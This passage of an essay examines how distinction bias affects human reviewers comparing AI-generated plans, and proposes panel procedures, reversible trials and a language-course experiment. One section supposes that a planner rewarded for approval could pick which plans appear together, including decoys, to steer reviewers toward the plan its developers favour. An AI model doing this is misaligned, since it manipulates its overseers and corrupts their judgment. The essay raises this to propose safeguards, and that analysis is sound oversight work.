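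Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether students would do better with them. The experts scored the two plans side by side, and the gap might have been smaller than 0.58 if separate readers had scored each plan. Still, researchers read many plans and can probably recognize a good one without another to compare it with, as students can with grades. Hsee and Zhang cite earlier findings that experts' preferences are more stable across situations than novices' preferences. Their theory gives more reason to worry about reviewers judging a kind of district that nobody has seen.

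People comparing AI-proposed plans would be rating conditions that nobody yet lives in. The economist Bernard van Praag, whom Hsee and Zhang cite, argues that people's ratings of imaginary incomes generally rise more steeply with income than their ratings of their own incomes. The theory predicts the same pattern for plans, but the income pattern also fits other explanations, such as people getting used to what they earn.

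### When a plan crosses the line between good and bad

Reviewers can also underestimate a difference that matters. Suppose most parents in a district let their children walk to school alone if the walk takes 15 minutes or less. One plan puts the school a 17-minute walk from most homes, and another puts it 14 minutes away. A reviewer who doesn't know about the 15-minute limit may see only a three-minute difference, but under the first plan many parents would have to walk to school and back twice a day.

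If a third plan puts the school 40 minutes away, the walks of 14 and 17 minutes will look almost identical. Comparing the plans may then make reviewers underpredict how different those two walks would feel, as it did for the difference between the poet having no buyers and having 80.

Comparing plans may also lead people to give too little weight to drawbacks. Hsee and Zhang report that Willemsen and Keren found that negative features influence people more when they judge an option alone than when they compare options. A plan with one serious fault could therefore seem tolerable on a shortlist but annoy the people living with it every day.

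Before reading any plans, reviewers could guard against this by finding out what limits the inhabitants would set on each attribute. For the school, they would ask parents in similar places how long a walk they would let a child take alone. Parents will give different answers, which is useful. If 30 percent name a limit between 14 and 17 minutes, the three minutes make a large difference to those families and very little to the rest. But the survey takes time and can cover only attributes that people already know.

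### What inhabitants learn that reviewers don't know

The advice to judge each plan alone depends on the reviewer being in much the same position as an inhabitant, and she isn't when the outcomes are unfamiliar. Suppose an AI-run medical service would answer non-urgent questions within 4 hours under one plan and within 30 hours under another, and no reviewer has used such a service. Like the students who rated an unfamiliar exam score with nothing to compare it to, reviewers who each see only one plan would rate 4 hours and 30 hours about the same. An inhabitant who has waited 30 hours for advice about a child's rash will have a firm opinion about the delay.

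Hsee and colleagues assume, unless they say otherwise, that people who judge different options separately all know the same things about the attribute. To choose well by imagining each plan on its own, a reviewer also needs to know what the people living under it will know. Hsee and Zhang's participants had this knowledge, because any student has eaten chocolate and can remember a failure. This may be why those who predicted their feelings about a single option did so accurately. Their accuracy doesn't show that reviewers could predict how people will feel about a service that doesn't exist yet.

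The objection could go further. If inhabitants come to know response times as well as students know grades, their separate curve will become as steep as the reviewers' joint curve. Reviewers who compared the plans would then have been right to expect a large difference, and those who judged one plan alone would have missed it.

Side-by-side comparison probably exaggerates differences more for features that stay fixed in daily life, because people learn what a good value is by experiencing different ones. Response times vary from week to week, so a resident soon learns what fast and slow answers are like. The size of her kitchen never changes, and after twenty years she may know little about how she would feel in a larger one. This is a conjecture, but the housing lottery fits it, since a house's location is also fixed and the students were about equally happy wherever they lived.

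Living with a plan can also shrink a difference. If one group always waits 30 hours and another always waits 4, each may come to see its own wait as normal and feel neutral about it. A reviewer can't tell beforehand whether people will learn to mind the delay or get used to it.

When an attribute is unfamiliar, comparing plans side by side lets the reviewer see what she couldn't by judging each one separately, such as that one wait is more than seven times as long as the other. That gives her a reason to investigate the attribute, but to decide how much weight to give it, she needs evidence from people who have lived with something similar.

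### Who decides which plans appear together

The system that generates the plans may also decide which of them the reviewers see side by side. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), a paper on recommender systems, lists distinction bias and the decoy effect among the effects that are important to model when a system shows several items at once. Its definition of distinction bias is looser than Hsee and Zhang's, since it covers any tendency to see two items as more distinct when they are viewed together than when they are viewed separately. A system that models the bias well could correct for it or exploit it.

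Some planners already model what a person can evaluate. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe an assistant that proposes one change at a time to something a person is working on, such as a piece of software. In their model, she accepts a proposal with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*κ*(Δ*V* − *ρ* *g*(*d*)))).

Here Δ*V* is how much better the result would be by her own values, and *d* is how far the proposal departs from what she has now. The function *g* turns that distance into a burden of evaluation, *ρ* is how much that burden matters to her, and *κ* is how decisively she responds.

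In Zhu and colleagues' illustration, a proposal's value is proportional to its distance, the burden of assessing it grows with the square of the distance, *ρ* is 0.5 and *κ* is 1. With these values, the model predicts that she accepts a proposal at distance 1 about 62 percent of the time. A proposal at distance 3 is three times as valuable, but she accepts it only about 18 percent of the time because it is much harder to assess. So the planner can't conclude that a plan was worse for her because she rejected it.

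Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person will probably reject the proposals from which the planner learns most about *ρ*. In the illustration, the most informative proposal lies at a distance of about 3. A planner that looks ahead may therefore show a reviewer a proposal that she probably won't adopt, to learn about her. In simulations, this planner did better than simpler ones when the burden of evaluation was the main obstacle. No people took part, and the planner never had to choose a set of plans.

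Extending the idea to sets of plans is a small inference. Zhu and colleagues reward their planner for how good the final result is by the person's own values. Suppose a planner were instead rewarded whenever reviewers approved the plan its developers favour. It should show both cultural programmes together if the developers favour the 240 concerts, and send them to different reviewers if they favour 80 of each. To hide the difference between a 14-minute and a 17-minute walk to school, it could add a plan with a 40-minute walk. It would not need false statements or a theory of psychology, because it could learn by trial and error which combinations work.

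Judgments of unfamiliar plans would be the easiest to influence in this way. Hsee and colleagues cite Beattie and Baron's finding that the range of values people are given changes their ratings only for things they don't know well.

One protection is to choose the shortlist by a rule, such as showing every plan that passes the critics' checks or a random sample of them. Reading every plan may take too long, and a random sample can leave out the best one. Another protection is to put the same plan on two different shortlists, give each to a separate panel, and check whether the plan's rank changes relative to the plans that appear on both. This detects the influence of the other plans, but it requires a second panel and doesn't show which ranking to trust.

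### Procedures for reviewers

Hsee and Zhang describe three ways a salesperson could let a customer try two sets of loudspeakers. In the most comparative version, the sets stand side by side and the customer switches between them with a remote control. In the middle version, they are still side by side, but he concentrates on one set and writes down his overall impression before turning to the other. In the least comparative version, the sets are in different rooms, and he listens to one, writes down his impression, has a cup of tea, and then hears the other.

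Hsee and Zhang suspect, but did not test, that the customer is most likely to choose well with separate rooms and least likely with the remote control. Yang, Hsee and colleagues (2011) take up the same theme in *The supremacy of singular subjectivity*, whose subtitle refers to improving decisions by removing "objective specifications and direct comparisons".

For plans, the equivalent of separate rooms is to read each plan on a different day and write an overall impression of it before opening the next. This is easy with two plans but slow with ten, and reviewers will still remember the earlier plans. Removing the specifications as well would be reckless in a public decision, because they can include accident risk and lives saved, which matter even if the inhabitants never feel the difference. Separate impressions can also mislead in the way *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) demonstrated with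 the broken dinnerware.

Scoring each plan alone and comparing them afterwards keeps some of the benefits of both methods. The separate scores come from a reader who is closer to the inhabitants' position, and the comparison catches what she missed. But scores given one at a time depend on order and mood. *Mood and Comparative Judgment* (Qiu and Yeung, 2008) reports experiments in which happy people who rated each option as they met it liked the first one more than unhappy people did. When people saw every option before rating any, the happy ones favoured the last. Giving each reviewer the plans in a different random order should largely cancel out these effects, but only with a fair number of reviewers.

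Scientists already score AI-written plans. Ichikawa, Iemoto and colleagues collected 32 one-page plans for eight research projects, written by people and by three AI models, and four human reviewers scored them against a rubric without knowing who had written each one. Such scoring is less comparative than picking a winner, but it isn't strictly separate evaluation, because a reviewer who scored all four plans for a project would have remembered the earlier ones.

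Reviewers could also declare a tie, which is often the right answer because one research idea can lead to several equally reasonable plans (*Idea2Plan*, 2025). The method for identifying ties matters, though. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), an AI judge must pick one of two answers, then judge them again in the opposite order, and the system records a tie only if the verdicts conflict. This can catch arbitrary choices, but it would miss distinction bias, because a slightly larger kitchen will look larger in either order. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a language model simulates one person's judgments, first deciding whether the person has any preference and only then which option they prefer.

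A panel could borrow this order of questions but reword the first. Reviewers would first say whether someone living under only one of the plans would notice how they differ on an attribute, and would use that attribute to choose only if the answer is yes. If the plans tie, the panel still has to pick one, and it can do so by price, by how easily the district could undo each plan, or by lot. It should first set aside differences that matter without being felt, such as small risks of death, and judge those by the numbers.

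Some evidence suggests that wording and training can change how people compare options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people pairs of clips from a simple driving game in which players lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One clip might end with more points while the other contained better decisions, so people's preference could depend on which standard they applied. People followed a given standard closely when the researchers showed them the relevant figures or trained them to use it. Changing only the question also helped, but reliably only for some standards and settings.

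In a follow-up, people trained in one setting failed to apply one of the standards in a new setting, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the training may have tired them. A line on a form asking reviewers to imagine living with only one plan might do little, since choosers in the chocolate study got almost the same instruction and still exaggerated the differences. Training is more promising, but it may not carry over to plans about a different subject.

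Separate panels avoid the problem of memory. Each panel rates one plan, and another panel compares them all. A difference that appears in both kinds of rating is probably one that inhabitants would notice, while a difference that appears only in the comparison needs checking before anyone pays for it. This method needs many people. In the poem book study, ratings of a single scenario had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.72 points, the gap between 80 and 240 copies, would require about 70 readers per plan, or 280 for four plans. The readers would also need to know the attributes as well as inhabitants will, so even a large panel could miss a difference between unfamiliar plans that would emerge once people lived with them.

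A reversible trial avoids that difficulty. A few streets adopt a plan for six months, and then the district decides whether to keep it. Residents live with the plan, and by the end they have some idea of what a good response time is. Different streets should try different plans, because people who tried each in turn would compare them in a way that permanent inhabitants could not. A district can try out bus timetables and medical services like this, but not the position of a school or a chemical factory. Goel and colleagues consider carrying out a research plan the ideal way to evaluate it, but they abandoned this approach as impractical for open-ended questions.

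Trials can also mislead if each one is a small step. Buses that come every 10 minutes might be cut to every 11, then 12, then 14, and residents may notice nothing and approve each change. After several such steps, the buses may be too infrequent for people to rely on. Reviewers should therefore compare each new step with the original service as well as with the previous step. Comparison helps here because it reveals a decline that no single step makes obvious.

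### An experiment that could settle the matter

A direct test needs plans that people can live with for some time and that researchers can assign at random. The plans' attributes must also vary independently, unlike those of the tasks and chocolates. An online language course would meet these conditions. An AI system could write four plans for an eight-week course, combining either 80 or 240 practice exercises with either a weekly tutor call or no tutor. The number of exercises is a difference of degree, provided that few learners use up all 80, and having a tutor is a difference in kind.

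Four hundred learners each take the course under one plan, chosen by lot, without hearing of the others. After one week and again after eight, they rate how happy they are with the course. The question names the course, to avoid the mismatch between forecasts and reports that Levine and colleagues found. Three other groups predict the learners' ratings, in the same words:

- 200 reviewers see all four plans and rate each of them. They also choose between the plan with 240 exercises and no tutor and the plan with 80 exercises and a tutor, on behalf of learners who will know of only one.
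- 400 reviewers see one plan each.
- 400 more reviewers see one plan each and also learn the lowest, average and highest numbers of exercises in similar courses.

After the last rating, each learner says what she would pay for another month on the same plan, and the researchers record who dropped out. These measures don't depend on how people use a rating scale. A language test at the end shows whether the extra exercises helped learners who didn't notice the benefit.

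All the views agree that reviewers who compare will expect 240 exercises to please learners noticeably more than 80. They disagree about the learners.

| View | How much happier learners are with 240 exercises | Whose predictions come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison exaggerates differences of degree | Hardly at all, in week 1 or week 8 | Reviewers who saw one plan |
| Comparison shows what learners will come to notice | Little in week 1, much more by week 8 | Reviewers who compared |
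| Neither way of judging is reliable | Less than the comparing reviewers expect, more than those who saw one plan expect | Reviewers who saw one plan and knew the range |
| Flat ratings come from how people use the scale | Little in the ratings, but learners with 240 pay more and drop out less | Ratings alone can't show |

The choice between the two contrasting plans tests whether exaggeration leads to a worse decision. Hsee and Zhang's theory predicts that reviewers who compare the plans side by side will be too willing to give up the tutor for the extra exercises. If most of them choose the 240 exercises but learners are happier with the tutor, they have made the same mistake as people in the chocolate experiment. If they choose the tutor but still overrate the exercises, the bias is real but harmless in this case.

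With these sample sizes, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate exaggeration of about 0.65 points on a nine-point scale, assuming standard deviations of 2 points for the learners' ratings and 1.5 for the comparing reviewers' predicted gaps. An exaggeration of 0.65 points is slightly less than the smaller of the two in the original word list study. Dropouts would reduce this precision, and researchers would have to treat dropping out as an outcome too, since unhappy learners are the most likely to leave.

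The researchers could test the mechanism by showing the learners all four plans at the end of the study and asking them to rate their own course again. If the theory is right, people who were content with 80 exercises for eight weeks should become less satisfied when they learn that others had 240.
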